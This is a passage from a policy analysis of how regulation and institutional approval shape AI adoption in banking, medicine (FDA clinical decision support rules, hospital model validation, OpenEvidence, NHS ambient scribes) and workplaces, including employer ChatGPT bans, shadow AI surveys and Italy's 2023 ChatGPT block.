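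The evidence that banks rely on technology firms is stronger, given the 53% figure. Here the bank still makes the loan and answers to its supervisor, but much of the knowledge about how the model works stays with a supplier. If many banks buy the same model, they may make the same mistake at the same time. In the 2011 guidance, regulators already asked banks to consider risks shared by several of their own models, but a bank can't easily see which models its competitors use.

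### Too heavy or too light

Before the change, American banks complained more about how examiners applied the rules than about the rules themselves. In October 2025, the Consumer Bankers Association (2025) told the White House science office that the rules' principles were important and should apply to AI, but that supervisors' inconsistent interpretations created a barrier. This is a plausible cause of delay, because a bank that doesn't know what its examiner will demand may wait or prepare for the strictest possible reading.

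At meetings with the Bank of England's Prudential Regulation Authority in late 2025, British banks and insurers broadly supported the existing approach and saw no immediate need for AI-specific rules, according to Crowdfund Insider's *Bank of England and PRA Set Out Roadmap for Responsible AI Adoption* (2026). They may have softened any criticism because they were talking to their own supervisor, but the meetings were meant to identify barriers to adoption.

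In July 2026, Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, argued for lighter oversight of low-risk AI (Campbell, 2026, *Bowman*) and fewer requirements for smaller institutions (Randall, 2026, *Fed's Bowman pushes for lighter-touch AI oversight at smaller firms*). The first proposal is easier to defend. A drafting assistant at a small bank can do little damage, but a faulty credit model there can still turn away people who should have got a loan.

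Others think supervisors have already loosened oversight too much. Pape (2026), in *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system*, reports that state attorneys general want Congress to move in the opposite direction from the federal agencies, which spent 2026 excluding AI agents from their guidance. Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks* reports that the Senate Banking Committee's top Democrat has asked supervisors to scrap policies that make it harder for examiners to criticize banks, warning that they could obstruct oversight of AI risks. Patrick Harker, a former president of the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia, takes a middle position in *Bank examiners already have a good template for regulating AI* (2026), arguing that examiners can use tools they already have.

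Supervisors have relaxed the written rules while asking more questions. Six people familiar with the matter said that banking regulators were stepping up efforts to contain AI risks (Anand, Seers and Reggiori Wilkes, 2026, *Banking Watchdogs Ramp Up AI Scrutiny as Stability Fears Mount, Sources Say*). In September, state agencies, which supervise about 79% of US banks, also received questions, document requests and risk tiers for examining AI (Pape, 2026, *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI*). This could leave banks with the same uncertainty that the Consumer Bankers Association complained about, because an examiner's question can slow a cautious bank even when no rule requires it to wait.

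Those questions are also useful only if examiners have time to follow them up. In late September, Jonathan Gould, the head of the OCC, said he was limiting how many days examiners can spend at the banks they oversee (Sanneh, 2026, *OCC's Gould limiting examiner time at banks*). Five weeks later, the OCC gave its examiners a 16-component framework for assessing AI.

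## Medicine: device clearance, hospital committees and tools doctors choose themselves

In the United States, some clinical AI needs clearance from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before a company may sell it. A hospital then decides whether its staff may use the product. But every month, hundreds of thousands of clinicians consult a chatbot that they signed up for themselves.

### Which clinical AI needs clearance

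The FDA regulates medical devices, and software can be a device. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 removed several kinds of software from the definition. Software that helps to run a hospital, for example by processing bills or scheduling appointments, is exempt. So is some of the software that advises clinicians, known as clinical decision support. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), the guidance in force since January 29, explains the four conditions for this second exemption:

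1. The software doesn't analyze medical images, or signals such as a heart tracing.
2. It works from medical information, such as diagnoses, single test results and published guidelines.
3. It supports a health professional's decision without replacing or directing that person's judgment.
4. The professional can review the basis for a recommendation, and so doesn't have to rely mainly on the software.

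The last condition excludes software for urgent decisions, because the FDA assumes that a clinician with minutes to act has no time to check the software's reasoning. People also rely too much on automated advice, especially under time pressure, a tendency called automation bias.

| What the software does | Treatment by the FDA | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Schedules appointments | Not a device | Administrative support |
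| Lists treatment options for a diagnosed heart rhythm disorder | Not a device, if the clinician can review the basis | Supports a decision |
| Drafts a diagnosis from a radiologist's written findings | FDA does not intend to enforce device rules | Only one recommendation is appropriate, and the radiologist finalizes it |
| Drafts the same diagnosis from the scan itself | Device | Analyzes an image |
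| Detects sepsis from patient records and raises an alarm | Device | Urgent, and gives a specific diagnosis |
| Recommends treatment to a patient | Device | The user is not a health professional |

In January 2026, the FDA loosened its 2022 guidance on software that gives a single recommendation instead of a list. The agency now doesn't enforce its device requirements for such software if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions, according to the law firm Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026). Critics, including the chairman of the Senate health committee, had argued that the 2022 version added conditions with no basis in the law and held back innovation.

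### Two heart-risk tools, two routes

Whether the FDA enforces its device rules can depend on a product's intended use. In one of the agency's examples, a tool uses a patient's weight, smoking history, blood pressure and the result of one blood test to predict the risk of future heart attacks and similar events. The FDA does not intend to enforce device rules against it. If the tool uses the same information to predict such an event in the next 24 hours, it is a device that remains a focus of FDA oversight.

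The developer of the 24-hour tool has to assemble evidence, wait for a decision and possibly return to the FDA after a significant change, while the developer of the long-term tool can start selling immediately. A company that could serve either market therefore has a reason to claim only the long-term use.

That may be a good result if doctors use the tool as the company describes. But an emergency doctor could look at a long-term score when deciding whether to send a patient home tonight. The FDA judges the intended use, so the actual use can be riskier than the one it considered. Federal agencies could avoid OMB's rules in a similar way, by relabelling an AI use without changing the software.

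The exemption also gives developers a reason to disclose more. In another FDA example, software trained on 100,000 cases suggests follow-up options after a mammogram. The FDA treats it as a device because the developer doesn't properly disclose the inputs, the make-up of the data or what influenced each recommendation. A developer that disclosed enough for doctors to review the advice could avoid device regulation, and every hospital that bought the product would get the information.

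Language models fit this scheme badly. A developer can list a chatbot's sources, but explaining why it chose one treatment over another is much harder. In September 2026, MedTech Dive reported that no medical device on the market used generative AI in a regulated way. In August, FDA (2026) had requested comments, through a discussion paper, on how to evaluate such devices before sale and monitor them afterwards. The comment period closed on October 19, according to Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026).

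Groups representing hospitals and doctors want the FDA to hold technology companies responsible for the safety and performance of generative AI medical devices (Vaidya, 2026, *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices*). They argue that the makers are best placed to evaluate their own tools. The decision-support exemption instead shifts responsibility toward clinicians, because it depends on their being able to check the advice, which makes them the last safeguard.

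### Cleared devices that few patients encounter

Clearance allows a company to sell a device, but it is a poor guide to how many patients the device reaches. *Characterizing the Clinical Adoption of Medical AI Devices through U.S. Insurance Claims* searched 11 billion claims for billing codes specific to medical AI. The FDA had authorized more than 500 AI devices by then, but only two uses, assessing coronary artery disease and diagnosing diabetic retinopathy (eye damage caused by diabetes), had more than 10,000 claims each. Use was much more likely in richer areas, in cities and near academic medical centers.

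Claims data miss some use, because they don't show when a hospital runs AI on its X-rays without charging separately for it. The figures are also several years old. By July 2025 the FDA had authorized over 1,200 AI devices, and Manatt's *AI-Enabled Care Is on the Rise for Medicare Beneficiaries* finds that use grew in the public insurance program for older Americans between 2018 and 2023. Still, missing claims can't easily explain why there were only two common uses when 500 devices had been authorized.

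Payment probably explains much of it. Few cleared radiology tools have their own billing code, according to Radiology Business' *Radiology dominates FDA-cleared AI, but reimbursement lags far behind*. Two tools for coronary disease moved from temporary codes toward permanent ones partly because they had strong evidence of better outcomes. Payment rules can therefore create demand for clinical evidence even after the FDA has cleared a tool.

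If a hospital would not have bought a device until insurers paid for it, and the FDA cleared the device before then, the clearance process did not delay that hospital. It may still have discouraged some developers from building a device, but that would not show up in insurance claims data.

### A hospital's own review

Software that is exempt from FDA rules can reach a hospital without any outside check. Suppose a hospital wants a model that predicts which patients will be readmitted within 30 days of going home, so that nurses can phone them. The prediction isn't urgent, and in this example it meets the FDA's other conditions for exemption. The details are invented, but the steps are typical.

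The hospital's AI committee first considers the decision that the model's score will influence. A false alarm means one unnecessary phone call for a nurse, while a patient the model misses goes without help. The committee also names someone to be accountable for the model.

Privacy and security staff then find out which records leave the hospital, who can see them and whether the supplier may reuse them. If the supplier will handle identifiable patient data, US privacy law requires it to sign a business associate agreement, a contract in which it agrees to protect the data.

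The next step is local validation, a test on the hospital's own patients. The developer reports that the model flags 70% of patients who are later readmitted and 15% of those who aren't. The hospital runs it on 2,000 past discharges, of which 300 were followed by a readmission. The model flags 150 of those 300 patients, or 50%, and 340 of the other 1,700, or 20%. Nurses using the model would have called 490 people to reach 150 who were later readmitted. At the developer's rates, they would have called 465 and reached 210.

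The committee also checks for bias. Of the 300 readmitted patients, 30 do not speak English. The model flags nine of them (30%), compared with 141 of the other 270 (52%). The committee might approve the model on condition that nurses call every patient who doesn't speak English, whatever their score.

After launch, the hospital repeats these calculations regularly, because a model can get worse even if no one changes it, for instance when doctors start recording diagnoses differently.

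A hospital a tenth of the size would struggle to do the same test because it would have only 30 readmissions to learn from. If the model flagged 15 of them, the true share of readmissions it catches could be anywhere from about 31% to 69%, compared with 44% to 56% at the large hospital. For the bias check, the small hospital would have only three patients who don't speak English. It would need to pool its records with similar hospitals or use many more years of data.

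### How many hospitals check their models

In January 2025, Paige Nong and colleagues published the first national study of these checks in the journal *Health Affairs*. They used responses from 2,425 acute care hospitals to the American Hospital Association's 2023 information technology survey, according to eMarketer's *Most US hospitals aren’t testing their predictive AI models for bias*. The survey asked about predictive models, which can include AI, but not about chatbots.

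About 65% of hospitals used such models. Of those, 61% had tested them for accuracy on data from their own health system, and 44% had tested them for bias. So roughly a quarter of all hospitals used predictive models without checking their accuracy locally, and more than a third used them without checking locally for bias. Most hospitals with models used them for clinical purposes, with 92% using them to predict the course of inpatients' health and 44% to recommend treatments.

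Nong and colleagues found that 79% of hospitals with predictive models used ones from the developer of their electronic health record system. Such a model can come as a feature of software the hospital approved years ago, so there may be no separate purchase to prompt a committee review.

Hospitals were more likely to test models locally if they had high operating margins, belonged to a larger system or built their own models. Nong told the University of Minnesota that better-funded hospitals can design models for their own patients and evaluate them in-house, while others buy products "off the shelf" that may not suit their patients. The hospitals least able to find a model's faults may therefore also be more likely to have one that fits their patients badly.

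A later analysis of the 2024 survey by the federal health department's technology policy office (ASTP, 2025) found that 71% of hospitals used predictive AI linked to their health records in 2024, up from 66% in 2023. Small, rural and independent hospitals were still less likely to use it. Most hospitals that used predictive AI said they evaluated it, but fewer did so for all or most of their models. A hospital counted as testing for accuracy may therefore have tested only some of its models.

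Three quarters of hospitals told ASTP that several groups were accountable for evaluation. That can bring in useful expertise, but each group may also assume that another has done the work.

The hospitals that check AI tools most also tend to use the most AI, probably because they have more money for both. The surveys don't record how long committees took or which products they rejected, so they can't show whether local checks slow adoption.

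### Chatbots that doctors sign up for themselves

OpenEvidence is a chatbot that answers clinical questions using medical journals. Doctors sign up with the number the federal government issues to licensed providers, and they use it for free because drug and device companies fund it through advertising, according to Boing Boing's *Two-thirds of US doctors now ask an AI chatbot for treatment advice* (2026).

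In October 2026 the medical journal *JAMA* published a study of about 950,000 American clinicians who had used an AI tool. Monthly users rose from 355 in January 2024 to 703,265 in June 2026, according to Harvard Medical School's *First Large-Scale Study Shows How Doctors Use AI in Medicine*. Clinicians asked about 270 million questions over that period. The figures come from the company's records, so they avoid the under-reporting that weakens surveys. Surveys also show growing use. *Despite concerns, AI becomes daily fixture in physician workflows* (Vaidya, 2026) reports that physicians' use of AI surged during 2026, with many using it to make clinical decisions.

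Years after authorization, most AI devices barely appeared in insurance claims, while a free chatbot grew from a few hundred users to more than half a million in two and a half years. This fits the idea that AI can spread slowly through formal purchasing but quickly through personal use.

It is less clear how much of this use hospitals' approval rules pushed outside official channels. The Miami Herald reports that OpenEvidence bypassed hospital technology departments and relied on doctors using it without approval. Some doctors certainly did, but those who own small practices don't need a committee's approval, and some hospitals allow the tool. Others would have used a free chatbot on their phones even if their hospital had approved a different one.

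About a third of the questions were about treatment and only 14% about diagnosis. Depending on the specialty, between 35% and 88% fell outside the clinician's own field, with the highest share in emergency medicine, according to Nonalgorithmic's *When the answer will be there* (2026). Doctors sensibly looked up what they didn't know long before chatbots. But these questions are a concern because the FDA's exemption assumes that a clinician can judge the basis for a recommendation, which is hardest in an unfamiliar field and with little time.

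OpenEvidence's citations help only if the doctor reads them. According to the French-language post *OpenEvidence* (2026), an editorial published with the study warned that a citation doesn't guarantee that the chatbot has interpreted the source correctly or that the source applies to the patient. The post also notes that three of the study's authors work for OpenEvidence and that JAMA's publisher licenses content to the company.

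OpenEvidence allows only clinicians to sign up, which probably makes it easier to stay outside device regulation, because software that gives patients the same advice would be a device.

Hospitals have responded mostly by offering the chatbot through their own systems. Mount Sinai Health System in New York agreed to link to OpenEvidence from its patient records but did not give the company access to patient data. Its chief clinical innovation officer, Nicholas Gavin, told the Miami Herald that access could come later, after rigorous testing.

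In December 2026, OpenEvidence launched a version for institutions that works with any certified health record system. It charges no license or integration fee and offers hospitals a business associate agreement, according to *OpenEvidence Expands Enterprise Deployment and EHR Integration to Every U.S. Health System* (Pennic, 2026). At Cedars-Sinai in Los Angeles, which had integrated the tool earlier, over 60% of questions drew on the patient's record six months after launch.

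The supplier is responding to hospital review here, since a hospital's reviewers require a privacy contract and an individual doctor might not think to request one. Competition may explain it just as well. Hughes (2026), in *OpenEvidence rolls out free EHR integration for US hospitals*, notes that free systemwide deployment could set OpenEvidence apart in a crowded market.

Either way, doctors were using OpenEvidence before hospital committees reviewed it. A hospital that reviews the chatbot now is mostly deciding whether its doctors will use it with or without a contract. If the hospital rejects it, they could go back to using it on their phones. FedRAMP faced the same problem with Microsoft's GCC High. Because OpenEvidence is free, it also doesn't require the budget request that would normally make a hospital compare rival products.

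### England's non-compliant note-taking tools

In England, tools that listen to a consultation and draft the clinical note spread before they were approved. NHS England, which oversees the public health service, promoted them in April 2025 and set minimum standards. On June 9, its national chief clinical information officer, Alec Price-Forbes, wrote to NHS organizations that several non-compliant tools were "still being widely used in clinical practice", according to Sky News (2025). He warned of risks to patients and data, and of "financial exposure". He told NHS bodies to "pause, reject or stop engagement" with non-compliant suppliers, according to HSJ's *NHSE orders trusts to halt ‘safety risk’ AI projects*.

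According to a summary for members by the family doctors' committees for Surrey and Sussex (SSLMCs), a tool that summarizes consultations must be registered as at least a Class I medical device, the lowest-risk category. Before deploying the tool, an organization must complete clinical safety and data protection assessments.

BusinessCloud reported that several unapproved tools had come in through free trials or without formal commissioning. Like free sign-up to OpenEvidence, a free trial avoids the purchase that would normally trigger a review. But diversion does not explain every case. The national standards were about two months old when the letter went out, so some doctors had probably started using a tool before the standards existed. A count of non-compliant tools would have grouped these doctors with others who knew the rules and ignored them.

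Suppliers were quick to claim compliance. T-Pro, for example, published a statement that its product met all of NHS England's requirements, while also saying that its registration as a Class I device was still under way. British manufacturers of most Class I devices assess their own products, so registration commits a company to legal duties but does not mean anyone outside the company has tested the tool.

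In January 2026, NHS England opened a registry of ambient scribe suppliers to help NHS organizations choose. Digital Health's *NHSE publishes fresh guidance on safe use of ambient scribes* describes the registry as self-certified, so buyers still depend on what suppliers say about themselves. It also reports that East Lancashire Hospitals NHS Trust is hosting a program to deploy the technology across the NHS in England. In July 2026, NHS England wrote to trusts again about how device regulation applies to these products (*Medical device regulation for ambient voice technology products*).

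A trust that switched off its tool in June 2025 and waited for the registry lost about seven months. That is close to the longest delay the letter itself could have caused before the registry opened, because trusts could use a compliant product throughout. There seems to be no public count of how many trusts switched off a tool. The letter also left each trust responsible for its own safety assessment, so a careful trust and a careless one could reach different conclusions about the same product.

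American hospitals face a lighter rule for similar software. The FDA lists summaries of patient data among the functions that can be exempt from device regulation, so a tool that only drafts notes for a doctor to check can probably avoid it.

### Lives lost to delay and to bad tools

Sepsis alerts show most clearly what is at stake, because there is evidence on both a good one and a bad one. Adams and colleagues (2022, *Nature Medicine*) studied an alert called TREWS at five American hospitals. Among patients with sepsis whom the system had flagged before they received antibiotics, in-hospital mortality was 3.3 percentage points lower for those whose alert a clinician confirmed within three hours, after adjusting for how ill the patients were. Clinicians may have responded faster to patients who differed in other ways, so the alert may explain only part of the difference.

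Suppose the whole difference is real and a hospital has 400 such patients a year. If the alert led to prompt treatment for 100 more of them, it would save about three lives a year, and a six-month wait for approval would result in one or two additional deaths.

Epic's sepsis tool, by contrast, missed most cases in hospitals. A hospital that installed it unchecked would have paid for a poor alarm that distracted nurses, and staff might have assumed that patients it didn't flag were safe. A test on past records could have revealed the problem before any patient was affected, and it need not take six months because the hospital already has the data. For urgent tools like these, a fast local test is far more useful than a slow general discussion, but many hospitals skip it.

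The evidence on chatbots is much thinner. *OpenEvidence Clinical Question-Answering Platform*, a systematic review, found only 11 evaluations of the service. OpenEvidence avoided made-up citations and did best on questions that clinical guidelines cover. Its accuracy varied in complex cases, and it sometimes misread a source it had cited correctly. It also tended to reinforce doctors' decisions instead of changing them. If that holds in everyday use, hospitals lose less benefit by delaying the chatbot, and take on less risk by allowing it, than the number of questions doctors ask it suggests.

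Evaluators have mostly tested clinical AI tools on invented or exam-style questions. *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (Feng, Patel and colleagues, 2026) instead used 620 questions that physicians in 30 specialties had asked OpenEvidence. Experts judged the answers without knowing which tool had produced each one. This is a much better test for a hospital to rely on, but a good answer helps a patient only if the doctor acts on it correctly. The *JAMA* study did not measure what happened to patients either.

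Some harms, such as doctors gradually checking a tool's output less, would appear only after long use, as in Gans's model of learning by doing. A hospital group could look for these harms without delaying adoption at every site. If it can't install a tool at all its sites at once, it could choose the order at random and compare deaths, errors and readmissions between the sites that have the tool and those still waiting.

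## Employer bans and approvals, and Italy's 2023 block of ChatGPT

An ordinary company can let its staff use a chatbot without a regulator's clearance, and it can set its own conditions and change them quickly. In early 2023 several large employers banned ChatGPT, and some later gave their staff an approved alternative. That spring Italy blocked ChatGPT nationwide for about four weeks, which let researchers measure the effects of suddenly losing access to a chatbot.

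### How a company approves an AI tool

Approval usually starts when a team asks for a tool. Security staff send the supplier a questionnaire asking where it stores data, who can read that data, how it is encrypted and whether an outside auditor has checked any of this. Many suppliers reply with an audit report they already have, such as the SOC 2 report that FedRAMP accepts for its entry level.

Lawyers then check whether the contract lets the supplier train its models on the company's data, how long the supplier may keep prompts, and who pays if an answer infringes someone's copyright. Suppliers normally cap their own liability, so the company bears most of the loss from a serious mistake.

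Next, a small group pilots the tool for a few weeks. This is a good way to find out whether people like it, but it is unlikely to reveal rare errors or what thousands of less enthusiastic colleagues will do with it.

The last step is a policy for staff. *Chat First, Worry Later* (2026), a study of privacy and ChatGPT at work, asked employees which restrictions their employers imposed. The options included:

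- limiting ChatGPT to certain departments or people
- requiring training first
- barring documents above a set level of confidentiality
- requiring staff to anonymize what they enter
- limiting how staff share the output

Many employers had no policy at all. The study compared 103 participants whose organizations had one with 121 whose organizations did not.

A company can skip most of these steps for a harmless tool or add more for a risky one, as banks do when they validate models. It can also block the tool's website without starting the process.

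### Two bans from 2023

JPMorgan Chase restricted ChatGPT in February 2023 under its normal controls on outside software. In the summer of 2024, it began giving tens of thousands of employees LLM Suite, an in-house tool that initially ran on OpenAI's models. Employees who would have used ChatGPT from the start waited almost a year and a half for approved access to similar technology.

Samsung's chip division allowed employees to use ChatGPT in March 2023, and within weeks some had pasted in confidential source code and the contents of a meeting. After these leaks, the company barred generative AI from its computers and internal networks in May, describing the ban as temporary. In November it presented its own model, Gauss, which employees were already using.

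Both companies were worried about where their data went. JPMorgan solved this by putting OpenAI's models behind its own controls, and Samsung by building a substitute. It is unclear how many employees at either company used ChatGPT on their phones during the bans, so the length of a ban is only an upper limit on the delay it caused.

### What Danish workers reported

The best data on employers' rules come from Denmark. Economists Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard worked with the national statistics office to survey workers in 11 occupations in which chatbots should be especially useful, including teaching, law, marketing and software development. They linked the answers to official records of each person's job, pay and hours.

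*The unequal adoption of ChatGPT exacerbates existing inequalities among workers* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2024) reports on the first survey, which 18,000 people completed between November 2023 and January 2024. About 41% had used ChatGPT for work, with rates ranging from 65% among marketing professionals to 12% among financial advisors.

Some workers thought ChatGPT could halve the time a task took but did not plan to use it for that task. Of these workers, 36% said their employer restricted its use and 42% said they needed training. Restrictions were most common in occupations that handle sensitive information, such as financial advice and law.

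Employers' rules were therefore an obstacle for many people who expected a large benefit. But the 36% covers only that group, not all workers. People could give more than one reason, and some would still have wanted training if their employer had lifted the restriction.

The first survey also included an experiment in which Humlum and Vestergaard told randomly chosen workers how much time experts thought ChatGPT could save in their tasks. This changed the workers' beliefs for at least two weeks, but they used ChatGPT no more than the others did. Because the selection was random, this is causal evidence that information about the benefits wasn't enough to change behaviour over two weeks. It doesn't show which obstacle mattered, since employers' restrictions, lack of training and habit would all produce the same result.

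The second survey, in late 2024, drew 25,000 responses from 7,000 workplaces. *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2026) found that by then 43% of employers explicitly encouraged chatbots, 21% allowed them and only 6% prohibited them. Many employers had restricted ChatGPT at first because they worried about confidential data and inaccurate answers.

The table shows how use varied with what the employer did, for workers in the same occupation and of similar age, gender and experience.

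| Employer's initiative | Workers who had used a chatbot at work |
|---|---|
| None of those below | 41% |
| Provided a company chatbot only | 57% |
| Offered training only | 69% |
| Encouraged use only | 76% |
| All three | 93% |

Daily use was 7% where the employer did nothing, 18% where it only encouraged use and 28% where it did all three.

A company that approves and buys a chatbot but never encourages staff to use it may therefore see a fairly small change. However, Humlum and Vestergaard treat these differences as descriptive. Managers may encourage chatbots because their staff are already keen on them. Firms' age, size and other recorded characteristics explained only 1.3% of the variation in encouragement within occupations, which means many similar firms chose different policies. That makes the comparison more credible, but it can't account for staff enthusiasm, which official records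 don't capture.

The 41% also combines workers whose employers banned chatbots with workers whose employers allowed them or had no rule, so it does not measure shadow use.

The findings on pay have a stronger causal basis. Humlum and Vestergaard used difference-in-differences to compare chatbot users with non-users before and after ChatGPT's launch in November 2022. Users earned more, but they already did before the launch. Two years later, chatbots had made no detectable difference to pay or hours, and the estimates rule out an average effect of more than 2%. Workplaces that encouraged chatbots also didn't hire or dismiss people at a different rate from other workplaces.

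A Danish employer that banned chatbots until the end of 2024 therefore probably did not reduce its workers' pay by much. It may still have lost output, but the researchers could not test this because they had company accounts only up to 2022. Where employers did all three things, 19% of workers said chatbots saved them more than an hour a day. Chatbots have also improved a great deal since 2024, so a ban could do more harm now.

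### How many workers break the rules

The largest study of rule-breaking comes from the University of Melbourne and the accounting and consulting firm KPMG. Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues (2025) surveyed more than 48,000 people in 47 countries for *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence*. More than 32,000 of them were workers (Melbourne Business School, *Media and Events*). The fieldwork began in November 2024 (University of Melbourne, *Global study reveals trust of AI remains a critical challenge*).

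Almost half of employees admitted to using AI in ways that broke their organization's policies and to uploading sensitive company information, such as sales or customer data, to public AI tools. Three in five had seen or heard of colleagues using AI inappropriately. More than half avoided revealing when they had used AI.

Some of the "almost half" who broke rules had presumably broken a general rule about data or conduct, since only two in five employees said their organization had a policy on generative AI. Others may have misused approved tools, which isn't shadow use. It is unclear from the study's summary whether the figure covers all employees or only the 58% who use AI at work. If it covers only those who use AI, the rule-breakers would be a little over a quarter of all employees.

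KPMG helped pay for the study and has an interest in the subject because it sells advice on managing AI. But the university's researchers ran the study independently, and no other survey of shadow use has comparable reach.

Surveys by companies give very different answers:

- Lenovo, which sells computers and IT services, surveyed 6,000 employees of large organizations in 12 countries in December 2025 and January 2026, according to HRD's *Shadow AI rises as employees outpace workplace controls*. Between a fifth and a third used AI outside the IT department's control, as Help Net Security's *Shadow AI risks deepen as 31% of users get no employer training* reports.
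- In a survey by Cybernews, a security news site, 59% of more than 1,000 American employees used AI tools that their companies hadn't formally approved, according to the Journal of Accountancy's *Lurking in the shadows*. Among executives and senior managers the figure was 93%.
- Hale (2026), in *Companies are bringing in more AI than ever*, reports that half of workers use unapproved tools every month.
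- Udinmwen (2026), in *Several workers admit to using ChatGPT and similar tools secretly*, reports that two thirds of office workers secretly use banned tools.

These figures can't all describe the same workforce. Every banned tool is also unapproved, so the share of people who use banned tools should be smaller than the share who use unapproved ones. Instead it is the largest of the figures for workers in general. Differences in the surveys' wording and in who took part must therefore explain much of the variation. A worker who once tried a blocked website might count in one survey but not in another that asks about monthly use.

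Lenovo's range of a fifth to a third is the most cautious estimate, and Butler's 27% for government professionals falls within it. The true share would be higher if workers hide forbidden use from surveys, as students did. But companies that sell security or managed IT have a reason to publicize alarming numbers.

BlackFog (2026), which sells software to prevent data leaks, surveyed 2,000 people and found that 34% used free versions of tools that their company had approved. This use is easy to overlook because the employee can truthfully say that the company allows ChatGPT. TechIntelPro, describing what appears to be the same survey, reports that 33% had shared research or data sets through unapproved tools, 27% employee data and 23% financial or sales data.

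In the same survey, 63% of respondents thought it acceptable to use AI without the IT department's oversight if the company offered no approved option. This suggests that slow approval causes some shadow use, but people who consider it acceptable may not do it themselves. To measure diversion, researchers need to see what people do when they lose access.

### What Italy's block did to programmers

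Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT at the start of April 2023, saying that OpenAI had no legal basis for collecting personal data on a mass scale to train its models. OpenAI faced a fine of up to €20 million or 4% of its worldwide turnover if it did not comply, according to ITPro's *Italy’s ChatGPT ban branded an “overreaction” by experts*. The authority lifted the block in late April, after OpenAI responded to its concerns.

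David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky studied programmers on GitHub, a site where people store and share code. GitHub records every change to a public project, so the two economists could compare the daily activity of users in Italy and neighbouring countries. They published two versions of the study, with sharply different results.

The first version, *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, tracked about 8,000 users and reported that output in Italy fell by around 50% in the first two working days before recovering. It measured output by releases of finished software, which are rare. On an average day, 2.4% of users who listed an employer or other organization released something, and the block reduced this share by 1.2 percentage points. Neither broader measures of output nor releases by users who listed no organization showed a clear change.

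The second version, *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI*, replaces the first. It covers more than 36,000 users in Italy, Austria, France and Spain and compares the four working days before the block with the four after it. This time, Kreitmeir and Raschky found no significant overall effect on output. The 95% confidence interval for the change in the share of users who did productive work on a given day runs from about −4% to about +9%.

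Two results stand out within that average:

- Less experienced users, meaning those who had joined GitHub in 2017 or later, became about 10% more likely to produce something in the first two working days. Project owners also accepted more of their suggested changes. Both effects were short-lived.
- Italian users were about a third less likely to close an issue, which usually means fixing a bug or finishing a small task.

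Kreitmeir and Raschky suggest that ChatGPT often gave wrong answers to programming questions in 2023, and that beginners lost time because they couldn't spot the mistakes. ChatGPT may also have distracted them. Either way, the result applies to the models of early 2023 and is a poor guide to what programmers would lose today.

*Beyond Code*, by contrast, found that productivity fell 8.7% in the first week. The two studies measure different things and could both be right if as many Italians were active as before but each got less done. But three analyses of the same block have found a large fall, no overall change and a moderate fall, so even the direction of the overall effect is uncertain. The 50% figure should not be used, since its authors have replaced it.

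### How Italians got around the block

The evidence that people tried to evade the block is firmer. Kreitmeir and Raschky used data from other EU countries to estimate what would have happened in Italy without the block, a method called synthetic control. On the first working day, Google searches for VPNs were 52 points higher than expected on a 100-point scale, but the increase faded over the next three days. The number of people using Tor bridges, which are hard-to-detect entry points to the Tor network, was about 9% higher than expected throughout the week.

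The searches faded, which fits the idea that people found a VPN and stopped looking. But if overall output never clearly fell, its "recovery" can't be evidence that programmers regained access to ChatGPT. They could also have switched to another tool, such as GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant that runs on OpenAI's technology and remained available in Italy throughout the block.

*The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* notes that many companies forbid VPNs and Tor on their own devices, so the block was probably easier to evade at home than at work. A company can therefore enforce a ban on its own computers better than a government can enforce one on a whole country, but it has much less control over an employee's phone.

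In *The impact of generative AI on information processing*, Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues used software that detects AI-written text and found that financial analysts in Italy used less AI during the block. These analysts also issued fewer earnings forecasts than foreign analysts who covered the same companies. The comparison is strong because both groups followed the same company news. The findings suggest that a block can reduce some professionals' output even when many other people find a way around it.

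Scientists may have been harder to stop than other users, and bans clearly did not eliminate their demand for ChatGPT. *Where there's a will there's a way* (2024) looked for signs of ChatGPT in the abstracts of preprints, which are papers that researchers post before peer review. It estimated that ChatGPT had modified about 12.6% of abstracts by August 2023, and that use was higher in countries where ChatGPT was prohibited. This doesn't mean that prohibition increased use, because scientists in those countries may have needed more help with English, and some may have used other chatbots.

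### What investors thought the block would cost

An earlier working paper by Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues, *Capital Market Consequences of Generative AI* (2023), found that shares of Italian companies with more exposure to generative AI did about 9% worse during the block than shares of Italian companies with less. According to Mirova's *Capital Market Consequences of Generative AI*, the estimate was 8.7% and came from a difference-in-differences analysis with matched companies elsewhere in Europe. The match with the figure in *Beyond Code* is a coincidence.

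A 9% fall is far too large to reflect a month of lost work. If a company is worth 15 times its annual profit, losing an entire month's profit would cut its value by less than 0.6%. Investors did not know in early April that the block would last only four weeks, so they may have feared a long ban or stricter regulation of AI in general. Other news may also have hurt the more exposed companies at the same time.

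The share-price study is therefore better evidence that investors valued access to AI than it is of the block's cost. Investors might worry less about an employer's own ban, since the employer can reverse it at any time.

### What corporate buyers got from developers

The clearest concession to business customers came on March 1, 2023, when OpenAI stopped training on data that customers sent through its API, the interface that lets other software use its models, unless they opted in. It also limited how long it kept the data to 30 days by default. OpenAI attributed both changes to six months of feedback from API customers. This is unusually good evidence that a supplier responded to its buyers, because the company changed an existing default and stated the reason.

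The new terms did not cover people who used ChatGPT's website, so they would not have protected the code that Samsung's engineers pasted into it. Later changes filled some of the gaps.

| Date | Change | Who got it |
|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | OpenAI no longer trains on API data by default and keeps it for 30 days | API customers |
| April 2023 | Users can turn off chat history, which keeps those chats out of training | ChatGPT consumers who choose it |
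| August 2023 | OpenAI launches ChatGPT Enterprise, with no training on business data and controls for administrators | Organizations |
| July 2024 | OpenAI offers time-stamped records of conversations for audits | ChatGPT Enterprise customers |
| January 2025 | Anthropic announces certification to ISO/IEC 42001 | Applies to how the company manages AI |

Buyers probably caused the 2024 change too, since few consumers would want audit records. OpenAI said the records would help customers in regulated fields such as finance and health care, which often have to keep staff communications.

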